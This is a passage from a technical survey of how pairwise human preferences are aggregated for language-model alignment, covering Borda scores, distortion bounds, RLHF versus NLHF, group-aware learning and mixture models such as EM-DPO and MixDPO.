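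The simulated population wasn't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But an error of 41 degrees is still large, and a language model's imitations of people may disagree in more regular ways than real people do. The method has no protection when symmetry fails badly, as in the 10%–90% population at β = 5, where it chooses B. I expect strong skew wherever something matters a great deal to a few people and slightly inconveniences everyone else, as with captions on a video.

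### What averaging presupposes

All of these methods assume a common β and a common scale of utility. Suppose we know everyone's choice probabilities exactly from endless repeats. 10% of people choose A over B with log-odds of 5, and 90% choose B over A with log-odds of 0.5. If β is 5 for everyone, the utility gaps are 1 and 0.1, and A's average utility is higher by 0.01. But everyone's gap may be 0.1 in size, with the first group choosing more carefully (β = 50). B's average utility is then higher by 0.08. We cannot tell from choices alone which account is right, because both give every person the same product of β and utility gap.

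A common convention in voting theory fixes the scale by giving each person's favourite option a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. If A and B are the only options, everyone's gap between them is 1, and B has the higher average because 90% prefer it. Now suppose there is also an option C, which the 90% value at 1, while they value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The other 10% value A at 1 and both B and C at 0. These utilities satisfy the convention, and A's average is again 0.01 higher than B's. Adding C has reversed the order of A and B, although nobody's preference between them has changed. Gölz and colleagues don't use this convention and require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. This limits how much any one person can affect the average, but it doesn't establish that a gap of 0.1 means the same for two different people.

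The usual argument for averaging is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Society must then rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities. But the axioms don't fix each person's unit of utility, so treating people symmetrically has a definite meaning only once we have chosen how to compare their units. The theorem also concerns preferences between gambles, whereas Bradley–Terry utilities come from how often people choose one certain outcome over another. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge this second difference.

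Shirali and colleagues give another argument for averaging. Choices never determine the zero point of anyone's utility, so a well-defined rule should give the same ranking whichever zero points we pick. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages do this, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. This argument depends on a common β. If each person's scale is also free, rescaling one person's utilities can change which option has the highest average without changing anyone's choices.

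Even with a perfect common scale for utility, someone might care about more than a high average. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but if we multiply the utilities of two people, one from each half, we get 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A rule that maximises this product therefore favours the option that gives everyone the same utility. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right target. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of target a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

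## What does one model fitted to everyone select, and how much utility is lost?

Anonymous comparisons cannot reliably reveal average utility, because the logistic curve compresses large utility gaps. Most developers fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and favour the options with the highest fitted utilities. With enough data, this ranks options by Borda score, how often an option wins against a randomly drawn opponent.

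### The fitted model ranks by Borda score

Suppose a survey draws both options in each comparison independently from a distribution μ. The Borda score of x is

B(x) = Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y),

where an option that meets itself gets half a win. Now fit one utility r(x) per option by maximum likelihood, with β set to 1. With unlimited data, the fit maximises

Σ_{x,y} μ(x)μ(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

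The derivative with respect to r(x) is

μ(x) Σ_y μ(y) [p(x ≻ y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))].

At the maximum this is zero for every option, so

B(x) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The fitted model therefore predicts each option's overall win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The right-hand side equals f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(t − r(y)). Since f is strictly increasing and the same for every option, the option with the higher Borda score has the higher fitted utility.

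Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(x) to Zermelo, who assumed the data came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers mixtures. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. Shirali and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

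Some developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

### The ranking depends on which pairs people compare

Unlike its average utility, an option's Borda score depends on the survey, through μ. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and β = 1.

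| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If x and y are the only options, y wins 50.2% of the choices and has the higher average utility. If we add z and all three come up equally often, x has a Borda score of 0.62 and y has 0.55. The fitted model now ranks x first, although z is nobody's favourite and preferences between x and y haven't changed. The ranking changes because x beats z in 86% of choices, while y beats z in only 63%. The first type prefers z to y, and the second type's strong preference for y can't offset this because they already choose y over z almost every time.

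Even a rarely sampled option can reverse the ranking of two others. In another example, everyone values z at 4, and x and y come up equally often. If z makes up 2% of the sampled options, the fit ranks y above x, but at 4% it ranks x above y. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this effect.

Language models make this problem worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer, which raises that answer's share of the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, a remedy from Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, but the analyst must then decide how to measure closeness.

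The theorem also requires the two options in a pair to be drawn independently, so that every option faces the same mix of opponents. Otherwise, the fit can be badly wrong. Take the three rotated groups from the majority cycle at β = 5, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each at odds of 1.62 to 1. Add an exact copy of a, called a*, and an option w that everyone values at 0. Suppose people compare only w with a, a with b, b with c, and c with a*.

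These pairs form no loop, so a single model fits all four win rates exactly. In this model, the odds that a beats w are 4.15 to 1, and the odds that a beats its copy a* are 1.62³ = 4.25 to 1. The model therefore ranks w slightly above a*, although w has zero utility for everyone and a* has an average utility of 0.5.

Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about LM Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so different models face different opponents.

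The theorem gives each option its own free utility, so an option that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Real reward models instead compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors showing that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. The fitted weights suit most of the comparisons but can misorder a pair on which everyone agrees.

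### A 90% majority and a bland compromise

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value response x at 0.5 and response y at 1. The other 10% also value x at 0.5 but find y offensive and value it at −10. The average utilities are 0.5 for x and −0.1 for y. With β = 1, y wins 56% of the choices between them. The Borda scores are 0.47 for x and 0.53 for y, so the fitted model selects y despite its lower average utility.

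The minority already choose x practically every time. If they valued y at −1,000, the data would look the same, but the average loss from selecting y instead of x would rise from 0.6 to 99.6. Any limit on the loss therefore requires a limit on the range of utilities.

A single model can also favour an option that hardly anyone is keen on. Suppose a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of choices, so it has the highest Borda score.

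Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as options and estimated one set of utilities for each of three political groups. The third answer had the highest Borda score, but the fourth had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. This test is weak because it treats all disagreement within a political group as noise, and because respondents were predicting their own behaviour, not choosing an answer for everyone.

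### Measuring the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. In their model, a method sees the comparisons and returns a lottery π, which gives each option a probability of being selected. Let U(x) be the average utility of x, and U(π) the expected average utility of an option drawn from π. The method's distortion is the largest value that

max_x U(x) / U(π)

can take in any population, given unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. As before, everyone has the same β and utilities lie between 0 and 1.

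To bound this ratio, Gölz and colleagues trap the logistic curve between two straight lines. For utility gaps d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βd) bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope β/4, and above the line joining its endpoints, which has slope h = σ(β) − ½:

h·d ≤ σ(βd) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·d.

For negative gaps, the inequalities reverse. Now let d = u(x) − u(y) for one person. If d is positive, σ(βd) − ½ is at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)), and if d is negative, it is at most h(u(x) − u(y)). Since h is no larger than β/4 and utilities are never negative, both limits are at most (β/4)u(x) − h·u(y). Averaging over the population gives

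p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)U(x) − h·U(y).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is at least 0, so U(y) is at most K times U(x), where

K = (β/4)/h = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

K is the ratio of the curve's slope at 0 to its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how far the curve is from straight. It is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

To estimate realistic values, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone picks the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time. This implies β ≈ 4.6 and K ≈ 2.34, which they consider a reasonable worst case. At 0.1%, K would be about 3.46.

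### Why no method can avoid the loss

With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below K. The proof uses populations that differ in which option is best but produce identical data.

Suppose β = 5 and 2.47% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.53% value a at 0 and each rival at 0.01. The first group chooses a over any rival 99.3% of the time, and the second chooses the rival 51.2% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pooled win rate is one half. But a's average utility is 0.0247 and each rival's is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53.

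With m options, there are m such populations, one for each option that could play the role of a. Because comparisons in all of them are fair coin tosses, in at least one the method selects the best option with probability at most 1/m and otherwise selects a rival. The achieved utility therefore approaches a rival's as m grows, and the ratio approaches K as the majority's 0.01 also shrinks towards 0. The bound is weaker with fewer options. At β = 5, it is 1.43 for two options and 2.20 for ten.

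If each person answers several questions, an elaborate method might identify option a from which answers go together. Gölz and colleagues show that K remains a lower bound for any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to any option that loses a majority vote against every other option. To prove this, they adjust the population slightly so that option a narrowly loses to all its rivals.

The size of the distortion also depends on the zero point of utility, which choices never determine. Suppose we add 0.99 to all of the majority's utilities, so that they value a at 0.99 and its rivals at 1. Every utility is still between 0 and 1, nobody chooses differently, and a still leads by 0.015. But the averages are now 0.990 and 0.975, a ratio of only 1.015. A distortion near K thus requires a population in which most people get almost nothing from any option. I would be cautious about treating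 it as a typical loss for chatbot users, who may find most of the available answers fairly useful.

### Borda and maximal lotteries

Selecting the option with the highest Borda score has a distortion of at most K². To prove this, let x̂ be the Borda winner, x* the option with the highest average utility, and M the average utility of an option drawn from μ. Averaging the bound on win rates over all opponents gives

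B(x̂) − ½ ≤ (β/4)U(x̂) − h·M.

The matching lower bound for x* is

B(x*) − ½ ≥ h·U(x*) − (β/4)M.

Borda scores average one half across μ, so the winner's score is at least one half, and the first inequality gives M ≤ K·U(x̂). The winner's score is also at least as high as that of x*, so combining the two inequalities gives

(β/4)U(x̂) + (β/4 − h)M ≥ h·U(x*).

Replacing M with K·U(x̂) and simplifying gives U(x*) ≤ K²·U(x̂).

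K appears twice because the Borda rule may compare two options mainly by their results against a third. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which nearly all opponents are option b. Option c narrowly beats b, although b's average utility is almost K times c's. Option a only ties with b, although a's average utility is higher than b's, so the Borda rule selects c. At β = 5, a's average utility can be 1.37 times b's and therefore about 3.48 times c's.

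| β | K, the best possible distortion | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the lower bound on Borda's distortion is about β, twice the best possible. At β = 1, the choice of method hardly matters.

A method called maximal lotteries achieves K exactly. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that its pick beats any given option at least half of the time on average. One always exists. Suppose two players pick options x and y, and the first receives p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x) from the second. The game treats both players alike, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a random strategy whose average payoff is at least zero whatever the other picks, and this strategy is a maximal lottery. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always selects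 it. In the majority cycle with three rotated groups, it selects each option a third of the time.

The optimality proof uses the fact that the lottery π wins at least half of its comparisons with x*. This gives 0 ≤ (β/4)U(π) − h·U(x*), so U(x*) is at most K times U(π). The proof needs the bound only once because this condition compares π with x* directly, which the Borda rule does not do.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a training method from Rémi Munos and co-authors, applies this idea to language models. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model. Halpern and colleagues explain that in practice NLHF approaches this goal by self-play, training the model against opponents generated from its own earlier versions.

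A maximal lottery is not always better than a single fitted model. In the first example from Shirali and colleagues, it correctly selects y whether or not z is available. But it selects the offensive response in the 90% example and the medium summary in the summary example, because those options win every majority vote. The Borda rule makes the same two choices. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the total probability the lottery gives to that option and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are to the original.

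### Comparison with noise-free votes

Voting theorists have studied distortion since 2006, usually for voters who rank options without noise. Their bounds grow with the number of options m, even when all voters' utilities are put on the same scale, for example by making each voter's utilities sum to 1. Gölz and colleagues report that any rule that selects a single option without randomising has distortion of order m² or more. The plurality rule, which selects the option with the most first places, achieves this order. Borda has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that always selects the option that beats all others when one exists. Randomising helps, but the distortion is still at least of order √m.

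With Bradley–Terry choices, K doesn't depend on m. This is possible because noise lets win rates carry some information about strength of preference.

This advantage fades as β grows. K is close to β/2 for large β, so the guarantee disappears in the deterministic limit. It can become useless well before that, because picking uniformly at random among m options already achieves at least 1/m of the best average utility. With four options at β = 10, random selection therefore has a distortion of at most 4, while the general bound for maximal lotteries is 5.

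When β is small, K is about 1 + β²/12, so almost no utility is lost with unlimited data. But every win rate is then close to one half, and in the finite-sample guarantee of Gölz and colleagues, the shortfall from sampling error is proportional to 1/β. Keeping the same accuracy when β is halved therefore requires roughly four times as many people.

### RLHF and the reference model

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that RLHF would select the option with the highest fitted utility if developers trained without restriction. In practice, they start from a reference model and limit how far training may move it, so RLHF doesn't simply select that option. They usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. Distortion then compares the trained model with the best model within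 the same limit.

This limit can force RLHF to choose between options that the fit has ranked badly. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, β is 10 and 0.045% of people value b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Almost all comparisons include c.

Both a and b nearly always lose to c. But b beats c 0.050% of the time, because of the minority, and a beats c only 0.035% of the time, so the fit ranks b above a. If people compared a and b directly, a would win 73% of the time, but hardly anyone makes that comparison. If the reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing this, RLHF must choose between a and b. It moves almost entirely to b, even though the average utility of a is 0.1, about 220 times that of b.

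Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in examples like this grows exponentially with β. If the survey doesn't draw the two options in a pair independently, the loss can be unlimited at any β. In the earlier chain of comparisons, for example, if the reference model produced only w and a*, RLHF would move towards w, which is worth nothing to anyone.

NLHF keeps its guarantee of K for any sampling distribution, reference model and KL limit. The earlier proof still applies because the best permitted model is one of the opponents that the NLHF model must match.

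The case against RLHF relies on a severe mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies a version of RLHF that clips the fitted utilities. Suppose the log ratio between an answer's probabilities under the sampling distribution and the reference model is at most B. In a representative case, the distortion is then of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are the same, it is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

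The example at β = 10 shows how extreme the mismatch has to be. According to Gölz and colleagues, c's share of the trained model's answers stays below η if the reference model produces c with probability below e^(−2/η). For c to contribute no more average utility than b, η must be about 0.00045, which means the reference model's probability of c has about 1,900 zeros after the decimal point. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it suggests that the exponential loss is mainly a theoretical possibility.

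The reply is less reassuring for long answers, because B itself may be large. If the two distributions differ by 0.1 in log-probability at each word, always in the same direction, the log-ratio for a 500-word answer is 50. Developers can keep B small by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own answers, but reusing comparisons of other models' answers doesn't guarantee a small B.

In the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues write that RLHF can be nearly as useful as the best possible model when the distributions match. Their abstract states a weaker theorem, that RLHF is within a constant factor of the best achievable distortion, which is itself 5 at β = 10.

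### Serving different groups

A method with low distortion for the whole population can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues therefore study methods that give different users different lotteries, based on information such as their settings or custom instructions. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately for each. But one person can be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and 20 overlapping groups can divide people into more than a million combinations.

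Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of the user's groups and collects one comparison from the user. It then moves those groups' lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser, and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did well. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

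With enough data, no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats this policy by more than a small margin in any group. The earlier proof then gives a distortion of at most K in every group at once. The number of users needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. It also grows in proportion to m − 1 if GLHF draws one option in each pair from its current mixture, or to m(m − 1)/2 if pairs are drawn uniformly at random.

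The bound K can't be improved in general, because the information about users may be unrelated to their tastes. But the guarantee is much better for like-minded groups. Let W be the average utility that a group gets from its best permitted lottery, and let R be the average amount by which this falls short of the utility members would get from their favourites. With unlimited data, GLHF gives the group an average utility at most (K − 1)R below W. If R is 10% of W and β = 5, the distortion is at most 1.18 instead of 2.53. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows it, R is zero, so no utility is lost.

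Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated the ratings as utilities, trained on one simulated comparison per person, and measured average utility for people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and five defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion in the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

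| Method | No noise | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Each coffee equally often | 1.12 | 1.12 |

NLHF did worse for its worst-off group than picking a coffee at random would have. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Most of GLHF's advantage came from treating groups differently, since it did little better than NLHF when it put everyone in one group.

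The theory gives no guarantee for the noise-free column, where K is infinite, so good results there are encouraging. At β = 4, K is 2.07, and every method did far better than that. But the KL limit of 0.5 stopped any method from serving one coffee more than about 73% of the time, which makes very bad outcomes less likely. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data, partly because the groups' tastes differed from the average. GLHF's advantage may be smaller for groups chosen without such information.

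In a second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Picking an answer at random did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Neither experiment tested RLHF or the Borda rule, so the results don't show how a single fitted Bradley–Terry model would have compared.

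## How are mixtures fitted to human data, and do they predict better?

A developer who wants to serve people with different tastes separately needs to know which tastes exist and who has them. If we knew each person's type, we could fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group, and if we knew each type's utilities, we could work out which type each person probably belongs to. Expectation–maximisation (EM), the usual method for fitting a finite mixture, starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps.

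### One round of expectation–maximisation

Suppose type k has share w_k, and let L_ik be the probability that someone of type k would make all the choices that person i made. L_ik is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each choice. By Bayes' rule, person i belongs to type k with probability

γ_ik = w_k L_ik / Σ_h w_h L_ih.

Calculating these probabilities is the expectation step. In the maximisation step, we refit each type's utilities to everyone's choices, weighting person i's choices by γ_ik. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression whose inputs are +1 for one option in the pair, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so the refit is a weighted logistic regression. The new share of type k is the average of γ_ik over all people. We repeat both steps until the estimates converge.

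Suppose two equally common types of people choose x over y with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Someone who chooses x once belongs to the first type with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. After three independent choices of x, the probability is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.99.

| Times they chose x | People | Probability of belonging to the first type |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.07 |
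| 0 | 30 | 0.002 |

Averaging the last column over all 100 people gives the first type a new share of 51.4%. With only one pair, the weighted regression calculates a weighted win rate, which is 0.916 for the first type and 0.163 for the second. After further rounds, the win rates reach 0.902 and 0.131 and the first type's share reaches 54.3%. The model then reproduces all four counts exactly.

A round of EM never makes the fit worse. Because the logarithm is concave, each person's log-likelihood satisfies

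log Σ_k w_k L_ik ≥ Σ_k γ_ik log(w_k L_ik / γ_ik),

and the two sides are equal at the current guess. The maximisation step raises the total of the right-hand sides as far as possible, so the total log-likelihood on the left must rise by at least as much.

### Bad starting points and swapped labels

The likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may converge to a low one. If both types start with the same utilities, EM never separates them, because everyone's membership probabilities equal the types' shares and both regressions give the same answer. Analysts therefore run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit.

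Trying several starting points doesn't help when the data are uninformative. Suppose each of the 100 people answers only once and 55 choose x. If we start from 0.9 and 0.2 with equal shares, the update returns the same values, and it does the same for 0.6 and 0.5. Both pairs average 0.55, the pooled win rate, which is all the data determine, so the fitted types are the ones the analyst put in.

Some versions of EM assign each person entirely to their most probable type. With three answers per person, this changes the fitted win rates only slightly, to 0.909 and 0.111. With one answer per person, it puts everyone who chose x in one group and everyone who chose y in the other. Even if everyone chose by tossing a coin, the fitted model would then have one type that always chooses x and another that always chooses y.

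Swapping the names of two types leaves the likelihood unchanged, which Zhao and Xia call label switching. This is harmless within one run, but an analyst who averages results over several runs must first match up the types. Otherwise, they may average the tea drinkers of one run with the coffee drinkers of another. A good way to test whether the types are stable is to refit the model to random halves of the population and match the types between the halves.

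Zhao and Xia add that EM is often slow, and for most versions nobody has shown whether the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. Their alternative chooses utilities and shares so that the model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies of selected rankings and choices. They prove that this works for two types, given enough data of the right kind. In their experiments on large sets of partial rankings, it was faster and more accurate than an existing EM method.

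### How many types?

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable fit to the training data, because the new type can have the same parameters as an existing one. Analysts therefore compare models by how well they predict choices left out of the fitting, or use a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

A Bayesian analyst can instead put a prior on the number and let the data revise it. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, use a prior in which the probability of h types is

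g(1 − g)(2 − g)…(h − 1 − g)/h!,

where g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5, the prior gives one type a probability of 50%, two types 12.5% and three types 6.25%. The probabilities then fall slowly enough that the data can still support a large number.

Their model also sorts the options into blocks and gives every option in a block the same weight within a type. With 1,000 options, 20 blocks and five types, this means estimating 100 weights instead of 5,000. They applied it to 2,617 tumour samples, using the ranking of the 500 most active genes in each sample as one judge's ranking. The model predicted the rankings better than an ordinary Plackett–Luce mixture, and the groups of samples largely reflected the tissue they came from. These data are not human preferences, but the result shows that an ordinary mixture can have too many parameters even when real groups exist.

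*The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* (Santi and Friel, 2025) used the same kind of prior to sort men's tennis players into tiers of equal strength. Most seasons from 2000 to 2022 had three or four tiers among the 105 players analysed. The top tier was small from the mid-2000s to 2018, when Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray dominated, and has grown since. The model predicted results better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But the tiers group the players being compared, so this improvement comes from simplifying the utilities, not from modelling disagreement.

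### When can a mixture predict better?

If we have no information about a person, a mixture's best prediction for each pair is the pooled win rate. A single model that identifies the majority's choice in each pair will therefore be right just as often. The mixture gains an advantage once it is given some of the person's other choices or other information about them.

For the two equally common types with win rates of 0.9 and 0.2 for x, always guessing x is right 55% of the time. Updating the membership probabilities with one earlier answer from the same person raises this to 75%, and using three answers raises it to 81%. If we knew the person's type, we would be right 85% of the time.

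Real types may differ much less than this. Suppose that on every pair one type chooses x with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4. Someone who chooses x in 11 of 19 comparisons belongs to the first type with probability 0.77. Even if we were certain of their type, we would predict their next choice correctly only 60% of the time.

### Tests on simulated groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early application to language models, fitted a separate reward model to each type, assigning each person entirely to the most probable type. It then trained a language model by repeatedly improving it for whichever type currently had the lowest expected reward. GPT-4 played 60 annotators from two groups with different instructions, and EM had sorted all 60 correctly by the fourth round.

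Chakraborty and colleagues also showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices worse than chance. When the two groups were equally large, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's.

However, picking the type with the lowest reward is flawed because the zero point of each type's reward is arbitrary, and moving it could change which type counts as worst off.

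Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing regrets. They also combine EM with DPO in a method called EM-DPO. DPO takes an answer's utility to be, up to a scale factor, its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. EM-DPO starts with one copy of the language model for each type. The expectation step uses all of an annotator's choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each type. The maximisation step trains each copy on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type. To get a reasonable starting point, they first group annotators with a standard clustering method.

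A developer who can tell which type a user belongs to can serve that user the copy for that type. For cases where the developer can't tell, Chidambaram and colleagues train one shared model to keep the largest regret of any type small. A type's regret is the expected utility it would get from its own copy minus what it gets from the shared model, so the zero point of its utility cancels. After each round of training, they give more weight to the types with high regret. The regrets still depend on each type's utility scale, so comparing them requires the usual assumption that all types share the same β.

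For their first test, they simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They trained on 1,500 users with 32 questions each and tested on 400 others. EM-DPO predicted more choices correctly than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but fewer for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). Weighted by each country's share of the population, accuracy was 74.2% for EM-DPO and 73.9% for the single model. The test may overstate even this small advantage, because it gives each country whichever copy of the model suits its evaluation data best.

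EM-DPO did better on the average utility gap between chosen and rejected answers. For Pakistan, for example, the gap was 1.62 against 1.19. But doubling all of a model's utilities would double this gap without correcting any predictions. The shared model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. This is encouraging for fairness, although the regrets were calculated from the fitted types' own utilities, so any errors in the types also affect the test.

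The simulation also replaces disagreement between people with randomness within each person. If 84% of Mexicans support using the army against drug traffickers, each simulated Mexican supports it with probability 0.84. Real Mexicans may hold firm views on the policy, and their views on one question probably help predict their views on others. A mixture could use these patterns in real data, but the simulation removes them within each country.

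The second test used three artificial personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated user chose only once, from two or three phrases. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly. The last row weights the personalities by their shares of 30%, 30% and 40%.

| | Single DPO model | EM-DPO, pairs | EM-DPO, sets of three | Separate models, types known |
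|---|---|---|---|---|
| First personality | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| Its opposite | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.4 | 77.3 |
| Third personality | 66.6 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 71.0 |
| Everyone | 58.0 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 74.4 |

With pairs, the mixture did no better overall than a single model, as we would expect when users with opposite tastes each answer only once. Sets of three improved results for the opposed personalities but closed only a small part of the gap to models trained on known types. Even when identifiability guarantees a unique right answer, EM may not find it. The regrets are reported for four fitted types, although the population had only three personalities, so we can't infer the number of real groups from the fit.

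*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits Plackett–Luce mixtures to rankings of more than two items. It assigns each ranking, rather than each person, to a type, and the number of types is chosen in advance. In a synthetic experiment with three or four types, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons sorted them into types no better than random guessing, while one fitted to longer rankings recovered the types. On two datasets with constructed groups, UltraFeedback and PERSONA, the paper reports average improvements of 43.7% in sorting rankings into the right groups and 15.2% in predicting rankings, compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or a Bradley–Terry mixture.

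When the rankings are too short, Li and colleagues lengthen them by generating extra answers and placing these below all the answers people ranked. They prove that the longer rankings make the types identifiable, but the proof relies on how often each type would place a generated answer near the top. The procedure sets that frequency to zero without asking anyone, so it can't add information about tastes that people didn't provide. When Li and colleagues scored generated answers with a trained ranking model, 81% came below the existing ones. Tripling the length of the rankings improved performance by 4.6%, so the method may still be useful in practice.

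Type shares can also depend on the context. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry reward models and trains a router, on 50 labelled examples per attribute, to set their weights from the context. The dataset used to test personalisation states the user's criterion for each comparison, so it tests whether the router can follow a known criterion, which is easier than inferring an unknown one from choices alone.

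### MixDPO: letting the strength of preference vary

A mixture can have a continuous distribution of tastes instead of a few types. Economists usually fit this distribution by approximating the probability of each person's choices with random draws, as described earlier, and adjusting the distribution to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

In January 2026, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought a simple version of this idea to language models. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison with utility gap d the probability σ(βd), with a fixed β. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and uses the average,

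F(d) = E_β[σ(βd)].

Training adjusts both the language model and the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues try a log-normal distribution, for which they average 16 random draws, and a gamma distribution, for which they derive a formula. Training takes about 2% longer than DPO with the log-normal and about 10% longer with the gamma.

Since β is always positive, F(d) exceeds one half exactly when d is positive. In the model, people therefore agree about which answer is better and differ only in how consistently they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences, not their direction. If half of a population prefers tea and half prefers coffee, MixDPO can only represent that population as indifferent between them.

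MixDPO also averages over β separately for each comparison and ignores which comparisons came from the same person. This makes it equivalent to a model with a single set of utilities and a link function F in place of the logistic curve. Any improvement might come from the new curve rather than from modelling differences between people.

The new curve reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose the language model favours the rejected answer by a gap of 50. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training corrects the model, is about 0.1 with β fixed at 0.1, but about 0.03 with the gamma distribution that Imai and colleagues start from. The smaller slope could help if some labels are mistakes, whether or not people's tastes differ.

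They trained on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. PRISM contains choices by around 1,500 people from many countries, and Community Alignment also covers a wide range of cultures. They considered the third dataset, Anthropic HH, the least diverse because about 115 crowd workers produced it and it covers only helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often, on 425 test prompts, GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

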